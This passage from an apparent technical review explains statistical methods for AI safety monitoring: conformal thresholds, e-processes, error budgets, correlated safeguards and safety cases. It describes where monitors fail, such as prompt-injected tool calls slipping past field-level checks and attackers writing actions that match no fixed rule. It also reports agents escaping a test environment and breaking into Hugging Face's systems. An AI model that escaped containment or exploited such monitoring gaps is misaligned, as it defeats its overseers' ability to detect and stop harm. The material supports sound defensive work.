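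| Scorer | Different scores used | False alarms, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Caught, ordinary threshold | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

With Claude's scores, the ordinary threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. The conformal correction for 2,000 cases is only 0.05 percentage points, too small to explain the gap. Bista and colleagues attribute the gap to Claude's coarse scores, which took only 11 different values, so moving the threshold by one step can flag many legitimate emails at once. Two standard ways of rescaling the scores made no difference, because emails that shared a score before rescaling still shared one afterwards.

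Conformal calibration met the target with all three scorers but reduced the share of bad emails caught. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o's scores for this use because a system that misses 44% of bad emails isn't worth deploying. Averaging three randomised GPT-4o runs produced finer-grained scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

They also varied the number of calibration emails. With only 100, BERT's false alarm rate still averaged 0.6%, but the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points, so some calibration sets gave rates above 1%. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate emails, which a company can collect easily. The experiment does not test control of the miss rate, which would require the developer to have as many harmful emails.

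### Averages that hide a subgroup

A monitor can meet its overall target and still miss one kind of harm almost every time. Suppose nine of the 99 harmful calibration cases in the running example are attacks that the model carries out itself by running code, and the other 90 are written instructions. The threshold allows nine misses, so the monitor could miss all nine attacks.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) measured this effect in AI agents that act through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "send an email" or "make a payment". Each call has several fields. An agent that pays an invoice can properly take the amount from an email, but hidden text in that email might also change the account that receives the money. The monitor therefore has to check each field for whether untrusted text has changed its value against the user's wishes.

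Fields that specify an action's destination, such as the recipient or the account, made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation is in these fields, a 1% limit on the violation rate across all fields allows a rate of about 8% among them. On one benchmark, a monitor with an overall limit of 10% let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but those included every destination field that had been attacked.

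The remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. In six models, this kept violations in destination fields to at most 0.3% on average, below the 1% target. It also stopped much legitimate work. The agents completed 35.1% of their tasks without any defence, 9.9% when every flagged call was rejected, and 25.2% when flagged values were replaced with trusted ones. Rahman and colleagues estimated these figures from recorded runs, so they did not observe how an agent would respond to a block.

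Separate thresholds also need separate calibration cases, and the rarest kinds of harm have the fewest. For passwords and other credentials, each calibration set contained between 0 and 22 fields, far short of the 99 needed to control a 1% rate on average. All six models together provided only about 91, and a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes about 300. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined credentials with other high-risk fields. The limit then applies only to the combined group, so credentials could again exceed it unnoticed.

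Their violation rate is a share of all fields of a given kind, including fields that nobody attacked. More than 80% of destination fields in their data were attacked, so counting the rest made little difference there. In a service where attacks are rare, however, a monitor could meet the same target and let most attacks through.

### Harm unlike the calibration cases

Exchangeability fails when real uses differ from the calibration cases. In the email experiment, Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another. The false alarm rate rose to 2.1%, twice the target.

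A standard result limits the damage:

average miss rate ≤ target + total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if real and calibration cases have the same distribution, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. Suppose 20% of real harmful uses are of a kind missing from the 99 calibration cases, and the rest have the same distribution as those cases. The distance is then at most 0.2, so the limit on the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%.

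Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, applied this to software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Hasan divided hazardous cases into ten biological families and, in each of ten rounds, tested the software on one family left out of training and calibration. The target miss rate was 5%, but the estimated distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, which raised the limit on the miss rate to between 24% and 49%.

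The screen missed no hazardous cases in any round. This observed miss rate of zero is well below the limits, but each round tested only 5 to 29 hazardous cases. Catching five out of five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 45%. The limits are also uncertain, because Hasan estimated the distances roughly from histograms.

In another run, the screen used a single signal that could barely distinguish hazardous cases in the missing family from harmless ones. The guarantee on the miss rate still held, but only because calibration lowered the threshold until the screen flagged every harmless order, which made the screen useless.

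Each round had only about 55 hazardous calibration cases, so the lowest miss rate it could control was about 1.8%, before any allowance for shift. Hasan argues that the shortage of data is the real obstacle to a 0.1% target, and that a public database with about 6,000 known hazards could supply the 999 cases this target requires.

#### Artificial harmful examples

Developers who lack real harmful cases usually write their own or have a model generate them. These examples may be easier to catch than real ones, because their authors have no reason to hide what they are doing, or because the examples all follow the same pattern.

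Suppose the developer's 99 cases are artificial and score one standard deviation higher on average than real harmful uses. The threshold is then one standard deviation too high. The developer still measures the intended 10% miss rate on the artificial cases, but the monitor misses about 39% of the real ones. The higher threshold also cuts false alarms from 10,000 a day to about 200, so the developer may well conclude that the monitor is better than expected.

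The tool-call study found a difference of this kind. Its detector relied largely on words that the agent had copied exactly from the attacker's text. A violated field scored higher than an untouched one about 76% of the time when those words were present, but only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when they were absent. Against a target of 2%, a threshold calibrated on the copied text then let through violations in 4.8% of destination fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the harder attacks cut the average to 0.04%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

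Records of real incidents are a useful check on a monitor. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI tested its expanded monitor by replaying its most serious incident of 2026, in which its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident. In a new incident in September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network, and the monitor caught it within 15 minutes.

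Both results are encouraging, but two catches in two cases are compatible with a detection rate as low as 22%. OpenAI expanded the monitor after the Hugging Face incident and knew what to look for, so the replay is weaker evidence than the September case. Such a list also leaves out any incidents that nobody has noticed.

### Reviewing the alarms

Someone has to decide what to do about each alarm. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each, 10,000 alarms a day take 500 hours to review, which requires about 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

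A developer who can review only 1,000 alarms a day should raise the threshold rather than review a random tenth of the alarms from the lower one. The random tenth would include, on average, only 0.9 of the nine harmful uses the monitor caught. Raising the threshold to a false alarm rate of 0.01% produces about 1,000 alarms, which include 7.4 of the day's 10 harmful uses. Keeping the lower threshold but reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first has the same effect.

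More automated checks can also shorten the queue of alarms. OpenAI starts with small detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to a series of more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. An investigator that relies on it may therefore wrongly dismiss an alarm.

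A monitor can send few alerts to people even when it checks many sessions. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. It sent about 1,000 moderate alerts to human reviewers, or about seven a day, and many of those came from deliberate tests. No session reached the highest alert level. A low number of alerts makes review practical but doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed.

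#### When nobody can resolve an alarm

Reviewers sometimes can't tell whether an alarm is real. In August 2026, OpenAI set a rule for the most serious alerts, those that indicate a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and all use of Astra with tools.

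This applies the "safety must be shown" policy to a single alarm. Under the opposite policy, the activity would continue, so an unresolved alarm would have the same effect as a miss.

Even with the time limit, up to an hour can pass before a pause, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor's first sign of trouble. An hour would have been soon enough in the Hugging Face case, but an agent that can delete files or copy data may do its damage in minutes. Stopping the model takes little of that time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, an OpenAI system that blocks further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests from research jobs.

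A rule like OpenAI's is practical only if false alarms are rare or pauses cause little disruption. Suppose the developer in the running example adopted it for all 10,000 daily alarms and its staff could resolve 99% of them in time. The remaining 1% would cause about 100 pauses a day. That would be unworkable if each pause stopped the whole service, but only a minor nuisance if each stopped a single session.

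The developer therefore decides to suspend a session as soon as the monitor flags it, and to restore it only if a reviewer shows that the alarm was false. It uses its 99 harmful cases to set the threshold. For harmful uses that resemble those cases, it can claim an average miss rate of 10%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 15%. Its staff wrote all 99 cases, so the developer doesn't know how closely real attacks will resemble them.

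## Repeated checks, many claims and error budgets

The monitor scores one session at a time, but the developer also wants to know whether failures are becoming more common now that the model can run code. For the first month, the developer limits the new feature to 1,000 uses a day and has staff read every one. The engineers' target is still a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, and the developer wants to find out quickly if the true rate is closer to one in 1,000.

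Suppose the staff apply an ordinary 5% test to each day's results. If the model meets its target, the test raises a false alarm on one day in 20. The chance of at least one false alarm over 30 independent tests is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

so the developer should expect an alarm at some point in the month even if nothing is wrong.

The staff could instead test the running total each day. Because successive totals share data, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly. For a standard 5% test, it reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced looks, but it keeps rising toward 100% as the looks continue.

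Checking results repeatedly also causes false certification. Suppose a developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.03%. It tests 10,000 responses and makes the claim if none fails. Otherwise it extends the test to 15,800 responses and makes the claim if only one has failed in total. If more have failed, it extends the test to 21,000 and makes the claim if the total is two. If the true rate is 0.03%, each check on its own would wrongly support the claim 5% of the time, but the developer following this procedure makes the claim 9.4% of the time. Further extensions would raise that figure.

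### A fixed budget for planned looks

One remedy is to decide in advance when to look and to divide the permitted error among the looks. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the looks are independent. This total is the error budget. With a budget of 5% and four weekly looks, the developer can allow 1.25% for each. At each look it finds the smallest number of failures that a model on target would reach no more than 1.25% of the time:

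| Look | Uses so far | Failures expected on target | Failures that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 7,000 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Week 2 | 14,000 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Week 3 | 21,000 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Week 4 | 28,000 | 2.8 | 8 |

Since failures come in whole numbers, the total chance of a false alarm here is only about 2.3%.

Statisticians who run clinical trials call this alpha spending. In Lan and DeMets's 1983 version, researchers fix a curve for how much of the error budget they may have used by each stage of the trial. They can use very little early on, so that only overwhelming evidence stops the trial, and save most of the budget for the end. More exact calculations also account for the data that successive looks share, which can make the alarm slightly more sensitive.

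A weakness of a fixed plan is that it can't be extended. If the developer has seen seven failures after four weeks, one short of the alarm, it can't add a fifth week because it has used up its error budget. Also, because the checks are weekly, a problem that starts on the first day can go unnoticed for six more days.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often the staff check the data and whenever they stop. To build one, the developer keeps a running product that starts at 1. After each use, it multiplies the product by the likelihood ratio for that use, which compares the worrying rate of one in 1,000 with the acceptable rate of one in 10,000:

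after a failure: 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10

after a clean use: 0.999 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.9991

If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the average multiplier is 0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × 0.9991, which is 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. The product therefore can't grow on average while the failure rate is acceptable. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi call this kind of quantity an e-process in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026). It is never negative, its expected starting value is at most 1, and under the hypothesis being tested its expected next value is never above its current value.

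A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 gives the alarm line. If the rate is acceptable, then

chance that the product ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, makes only fair or unfavourable bets, and stops on reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler reached 20 dollars more than one time in 20, the average final sum would be more than a dollar, which is impossible with such bets. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, over any number of uses.

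After 1,000 uses with two failures, the product is 10 × 10 × 0.9991^998, or about 41, which is above 20 and so raises the alarm. With one failure it would be about 4, and with none about 0.4. The second failure raises the alarm if it comes within the first 1,789 uses, the third within 4,347 and the fourth within 6,905. The true chance of a false alarm is about 2.4%, because the product is usually well above 20 when it first crosses that threshold.

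The guarantee doesn't require uses to be independent, but it does require the chance of failure on each use to be acceptable given everything that has happened before. One user who finds a jailbreak and tries it twice could set off the alarm even if the long-run failure rate meets the target. The developer can avoid this by counting all of one user's attempts as a single trial.

A threshold of 20 also does not reflect how bad each kind of error would be. Polson and colleagues show how to set the threshold from the prior odds and the relative harm of each error, much as Kaur does for the decision to release a model. If the developer thinks the acceptable rate is 50 times as likely as the worrying one, and considers a missed problem ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50/10, or 5. The chance of a false alarm could then be as high as 20%.

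#### How long an alarm takes

If the true rate is one in 1,000, the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.0014 per use on average. Polson and colleagues show that the average wait for an alarm is then roughly

ln(alarm line) / average growth per use

which is 3.0/0.0014, or about 2,100 uses. A direct calculation gives about 2,700, since the approximation ignores the jumps past the line. The wait also varies a great deal. There is a 74% chance that the alarm is still silent after the first day and a 7% chance that it is silent after a week.

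A long period without an alarm may also mean that the true rate lies between the two rates in the test. If the model fails once in 5,000 uses, twice the acceptable rate, the product tends to shrink and has only about a one in seven chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can watch for several worrying rates at once, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. But with five equally weighted rates, a single product has to reach 100 to raise the alarm on its own.

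To claim safety, the developer has to reverse the test and look for evidence against the worrying rate. Each clean use now multiplies the product by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by ten. If there are no failures, the product reaches 20 after 3,327 uses, and the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. An ordinary clean test needs 2,995 uses for the same claim, so anytime validity requires about 11% more. In return, the developer can continue testing after a failure, which adds about 2,557 clean uses to the requirement, or two and a half days in this trial.

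### Watching an agent step by step

The same idea can be used to stop an AI agent partway through a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts from a verifier, a model that scores each step the agent takes. As the agent works, the method uses these scores to test the hypothesis that the agent will succeed. The running product compares how probable the scores so far would be in a failed attempt with how probable they would be in a successful one.

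Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate these probabilities from past attempts, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the alarm line's false-alarm rate. Instead, they set the line using separate calibration data. They record the highest value the product reached in each successful attempt, then place the line high enough that, with a stated confidence, it stops no more than the target share of successful attempts.

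This step proved necessary. In experiments on mathematics and question answering, they also tried a version of Ville's line without the extra calibration, and it broke its false alarm target on two of three datasets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the results for a target of 40% were as follows:

| Method | False alarms | Failed attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
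| Verifier's scores, unadjusted | 60% | 84% |
| Ville's line with estimated ratios | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Sadhuka and colleagues also found that E-valuator stopped failing attempts earlier than the other methods, but simple calibrated thresholds were faster in the comparison by Schirmer and colleagues. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that catches additional, harder failures late in the process looks slower by this measure.

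The targets in these experiments are far too loose for a large service, and tighter ones need more data. The paper's formula requires at least 116 successful attempts for calibration at a 5% target, and about 10,200 at a 0.1% target. An agent that competently carries out a cyberattack would count as a success in these experiments, and Sadhuka and colleagues leave the detection of harmful behaviour to future work.

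### When the model learns from its own use

When a developer keeps training a model on its own conversations, each version affects the data used to train the next. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) propose a way to limit the risk of each new version. The developer lists settings that make the new version more or less cautious. The method estimates the risk of each setting from past data, giving more weight to actions that the setting would make more common. It then adds the same safety margin to every estimate, chosen to cover the largest underestimate on the list. If no setting stays below the risk limit, the developer falls back on a version it knows to be safe.

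The shared margin is needed because a developer who picks the best-looking setting will tend to pick one whose risk the data understate. Guo and colleagues report that the method met its risk target in tests that included answering questions and filtering medical claims. Its guarantee is approximate and improves as data accumulate. Guo and colleagues also assume that users' requests keep coming from the same distribution, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. The permitted error applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one error can still grow over many rounds.

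Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, aim for a guarantee that covers all rounds at once. Their example is a hospital whose medical chatbot learns from local cases every week, under a contract that allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. The system keeps a separate e-process for each of 15 confidence thresholds and releases an answer only if the model's confidence meets a threshold with enough accumulated evidence of safety. In their experiments, it was the only one of ten methods that stayed within its limit in every setting without withholding all answers.

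The guarantee includes some slack, which shrinks as more answers are released, and it covers only what the automatic check can detect. The method suits common failures better than rare ones. With a permitted error of 5%, the paper's rule for accumulating evidence needs about 2,200 answers to approve a threshold under a 5% limit and about six million under a 0.1% limit, even if every answer passes the check.

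### Late and missing labels

All these methods require the developer to know which uses failed. In the first month of the running example, staff read everything, so they learn of each failure the same day. After full release, the developer may learn of a break-in only when the victim reports it. At 10 million uses a day, 2,700 uses take about 23 seconds, so the alarm would be almost immediate if failures were known at once. But if reports take two weeks, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses will have failed about 140,000 times before the first report arrives.

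Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period and studies it in fraud detection, where banks often wait weeks for customers to report a false charge. During the blind period, an analyst can still watch for some kinds of drift, or change in the data over time. If customers start making different kinds of purchase, the inputs change and software can detect it. But if criminals start making purchases that look exactly like honest ones, the inputs stay the same and only their relation to fraud changes. In simulations based on about 590,000 transactions, Solozobov's indicators detected every change that affected the inputs and none that left them the same, which no method that looks only at inputs could have detected.

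For a language model, the equivalent is an update that makes the model comply with requests it used to refuse. The requests look the same as before, so monitoring only the requests would not detect the change.

Some answers are never labelled as correct or incorrect. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested systems that release an answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another where the model made more errors than the target allowed. Fixed thresholds and thresholds that adjusted during use both exceeded the error target in 14 of 16 cases. An anytime-valid monitor that received the correct answer to every question, including those where the system withheld its answer, correctly approved none of the 16. Kotte also proves that no such guarantee is possible if only released answers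 are labelled.

The developer in the running example has the opposite gap after full release. Its reviewers see only sessions the monitor flagged, so they never see the harmful uses it missed. Checking a random sample of the other sessions would provide the missing labels, but very slowly. If the monitor misses one harmful use a day among 10 million sessions, reviewers who read 10,000 random sessions a day would find one about every three years.

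### Restarts and changes in the data

The running product responds slowly to new failures after a long period without any. A month without failures shrinks it to about two trillionths. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that raises the failure rate to one in 1,000, the product takes about 21,000 uses to rise to 20, which is three weeks at 1,000 uses a day.

The developer can restart the product at 1 every week, but each restart is a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. A fixed budget can cover an unlimited series of tests if the shares shrink fast enough. One such schedule gives test number j an error of

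6δ / (π² j²)

where δ is the total budget. The shares add up to exactly δ, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, use this schedule in a test of whether a language model has written enough to stop. With a 10% budget, their alarm line rises from 16.4 for the first segment of text to 411 for the fifth.

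With a 5% budget and weekly restarts, the developer's line would be 33 in the first week and about 89,000 in the 52nd. The average wait depends on the logarithm of the line, so it would rise only from about 2,500 uses to about 8,100. The developer could also keep the line at 20 and accept up to two or three false alarms a year, which may well be the better choice if an alarm only leads to an investigation.

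Conformal test martingales use the same kind of product to test whether the data have changed. Software gives each new request a strangeness score and ranks it among the earlier requests. It can then multiply the product by 1.5 when the request falls in the stranger half and by 0.5 when it doesn't. If the requests are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. If the public's requests change so that 80% fall in the stranger half, the product grows by about 20% per request and goes from 1 to 20 in about 16 requests.

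An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless, such as the start of a new school term. *WATCH* (2025) describes a weighted version that adapts to mild changes, raises alarms only for severe ones, and helps identify the cause.

### Many claims at once

The same arithmetic applies when a developer makes many claims about one model. Suppose it tests for ten hazards, finds no failures in n trials for each, and reports a 95% upper bound of 3/n on each failure rate. Each bound can be too low 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is too low can be 40% if the tests are independent, and up to 50% if they are not.

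To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold, the developer can allow a 0.5% chance of error for each. The numerator is then ln(1/0.005), so each bound becomes about 5.3/n. With 10,000 independent trials per hazard, the bounds rise from 0.030% to 0.053%. Covering more hazards raises the bounds slowly, because the numerator grows only with the logarithm of the number of hazards. For a hundred hazards, each bound is about 7.6/n.

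The shares needn't be equal. If one hazard is much more expensive to test than the others, the developer could assign it an error probability of 4.1% and each of the other nine 0.1%. The bound for that hazard is then 3.2/n, close to the uncorrected bound. The bounds for the other nine are 6.9/n, which the developer can lower by running more trials.

A developer who doesn't know how many versions of a model it will release can use the schedule for unlimited tests. A clean test would support a bound of about 3.5/n for the first version and 8.1/n for the tenth, and the developer could be 95% confident that every bound it ever publishes is correct. Few readers need this guarantee, because someone deciding whether to use the current version cares about the claims for that version.

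In the running example, the developer has 95% confidence bounds of 0.11% on the model's failure rate per response and 15% on the monitor's miss rate. It can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of error would raise this to 95%, but the bounds would increase to about 0.13% and 17%. The developer keeps the original bounds and reports 90% joint confidence.

### Tests that nobody reports

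An error budget has to cover every test the developer runs, including those it leaves out of its report. A model that fails once in 1,000 responses on average has a 37% chance of passing a test that requires 1,000 independent responses without a failure. If the developer runs five such tests and publishes only the best result, there is a 90% chance that the published result shows no failures. The published upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate would be true for this model. But a model with a failure rate of 0.5%, for which the bound is false, would also have five chances to pass instead of one.

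Selection can also happen after the data are in, without any intention to mislead. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that could allow an AI agent's action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. Counting a referral as catching a dangerous action, rather than missing it, reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the safeguard that made many referrals. A researcher who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could have reached either set of conclusions.

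The usual protection is preregistration, in which the developer publishes or deposits a plan before testing. The plan states the event, the grader, the number of trials, the planned looks, the scoring rules and the division of the error budget. The developer can't foresee everything, but the plan lets readers see what changed. Yang preregistered the study, reports the results under both scoring rules, and lists the conclusions withdrawn during the analysis. However, the provider had answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested, which overturned a rule that Yang had fixed in advance.

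Reporting every result serves the same purpose. Kotte lists all 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target. The best of three methods could certify 80 of them at strict targets. Reporting only those 80 would have made certification look routine.

Preregistration doesn't make a test harder. A developer can preregister 1,000 easy prompts, pass, and report the result honestly.

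### Error budgets and risk budgets

An error budget limits the chance of drawing a wrong statistical conclusion. A risk budget limits the harm itself, as a probability or an expected amount, and divides it among hazards or parts of a system. The two are easy to confuse because both can be small percentages that add up to a total. Suppose a developer allots a 0.5% chance of error to its bound on cyberattack failures. The bound can then be wrong 0.5% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model helps with cyberattacks, which could be every day or never.

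*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers treat their risk tolerance as a budget for new capabilities. A developer who wants to improve a model's coding could, with expert advice, allot more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. The framework then links the budget to measurements. In an explicitly fictional example, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark needs a certain level of security to keep the risk of serious economic damage below 1% a year. Justifying the link between the benchmark score, the security level and the 1% is the hard part.

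*CENTRY* (2026) divides the budget by component instead, with separate limits for the risks from data, hardware and models:

total budget = data budget + hardware budget + model budget

If each limit is on the probability that one component causes harm, the sum of the limits is a valid upper limit on the probability that at least one component does, even if the components are related. But this only covers harm that comes from a single component. If a model is dangerous only on a certain kind of hardware, the risk is hard to assign to either the model's budget or the hardware's.

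Both documents are proposals, and neither settles how large the total should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved question about how developers can define acceptable risk in a way that is meaningfully tied to harm.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often stack several safeguards and multiply their miss rates. If two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful cases, this gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but only if they fail independently. The correct formula is

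joint miss rate = first safeguard's miss rate × second safeguard's miss rate on what passes the first

If two safeguards each miss 1% of cases, but the second misses 30% of the cases that get past the first, the joint miss rate is 0.3%. That is thirty times the 0.01% expected if the misses were independent, and it can't be calculated from the two separate 1% rates alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an equivalent formula in terms of the correlation ρ between the two safeguards' misses:

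joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates. A joint rate of 0.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. When misses are rare, even a tiny correlation matters. With two miss rates of 1%, a correlation of 0.01 is enough to double the joint rate.

Yang measured this dependence using 560 agent actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of fixed rules that matched patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

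| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges together gave about as much protection as 1.3 independent safeguards. The rules and the judge together gave about as much as two, though only seven actions got past both, so the true rate at which both miss an action could plausibly be between 0.5% and 2.6%.

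A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other safeguards. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Yang estimates that between 32% and 62% of the dependence between judges comes from actions that are hard for any judge to recognise. The estimate varies with how difficulty is measured, so the data can't show how much of the dependence comes from similarities between the judges.

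This experiment did not include an attacker trying to beat the safeguards. An attacker who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two open models against attacks that adapted to them. In every comparison precise enough to tell, combining the safeguards' separate results underestimated how many attacks would succeed against the assembled system. It also underestimated how many of a set of harmless requests the system would refuse, giving 60% when the actual figure was 83%.

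Testing the assembled system avoids the need to assume that its safeguards fail independently. If none of 3,000 independent harmful cases gets past both safeguards, the joint miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.01% this way takes about 30,000 cases. Multiplying two separately measured 1% miss rates also gives 0.01% and requires far less testing, but it assumes the safeguards fail independently, which separate tests can't establish.

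The developer in the running example has to account for both the model's refusals and the monitor. It can multiply the 0.11% bound by the monitor's miss rate only if that rate applies to requests the model has failed to refuse. The developer can't establish this from the 99 calibration cases, because its staff wrote them. The first month's trial could supply real examples of such requests, but if the model meets its target, 30,000 uses will produce only about three.

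## Stating residual risk in a safety case

The developer now has bounds on the model's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate, along with several assumptions it can't check. A safety case connects these by argument to the main claim, that the remaining risk is acceptable, because no formula can do so. Smaller claims support the main claim, and test results support the smallest claims. Each step also needs a side-claim, often a matter of judgement, that explains why the step holds.

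Barrett and colleagues (2025) work with a cyber-inability argument, which claims that a model can't make cyberattacks more dangerous. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the argument relies partly on noticing new kinds after release and taking the model offline in time. In their invented example, the developer claims that this takes at most seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. This total holds only if there is no delay between the steps, which is a side-claim. The evidence for the last step is a successful drill, which helps only if it resembles a real emergency.

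### Reasons an argument may fail

A defeater is a reason why a safety argument may fail. Barrett and colleagues describe three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For the developer's 0.11% bound, this could be a 1% failure rate in a week of real traffic. An undermining defeater weakens the evidence, such as a finding that the grader catches only 20% of failures instead of 80%. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if the model detected that the prompts were a test, the 10,000 clean responses may not support any claim about real requests, even if they were graded correctly.

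Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves a claim and every claim above it unsupported, however strong the rest of the case is. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system, or accept a minor doubt after assessing its risk.

That last option is awkward for frontier AI. Suppose the developer doubts that it would detect every new kind of attack within a day. To accept this doubt, it has to estimate how much harm an undetected attack could do, but it monitors for new attacks because it can't foresee them. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks that nobody predicted.

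People who build a safety case are poorly placed to find its defeaters, since they want the argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend having other people, including outsiders, try to refute it. They cite a case where an outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

To calculate confidence in the main claim, assessors first give each basic claim and side-claim a probability. They can then multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the claims are independent, or add up the doubts:

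confidence in the main claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the probabilities that each part is false)

The second method uses the same arithmetic as an error budget, so it holds whether or not the doubts are independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption.

The seven-day claim has seven parts, three supported by evidence and four side-claims. Barrett and colleagues gave the evidence-supported claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these by their values for the side-claims gives an overall confidence of 20%. The other method, which subtracts the total doubt from 100%, gives zero because the doubts add up to more than 100%. By either method, an overall confidence of 95% would require about 99.3% for each part. A full safety case has many more parts, and multiplying 100 probabilities of 99.3% would give only about 50%.

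Some of this pessimism comes from the method. Every extra uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence, so a developer who states an assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it unstated. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but that adjustment is also subjective.

It is also unclear where the probabilities should come from. One of them is the chance that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day, which no benchmark measures.

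#### A panel of fifty language models

Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain such probabilities with the Delphi method, in which experts forecast, see a summary of the group's answers and forecast again. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its forecasts fell below 10 percentage points. They weighted the final average toward instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

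The panel first answered 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the website's users, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is surprising because the users could draw on more than six months of later news. But calibration doesn't measure whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated.

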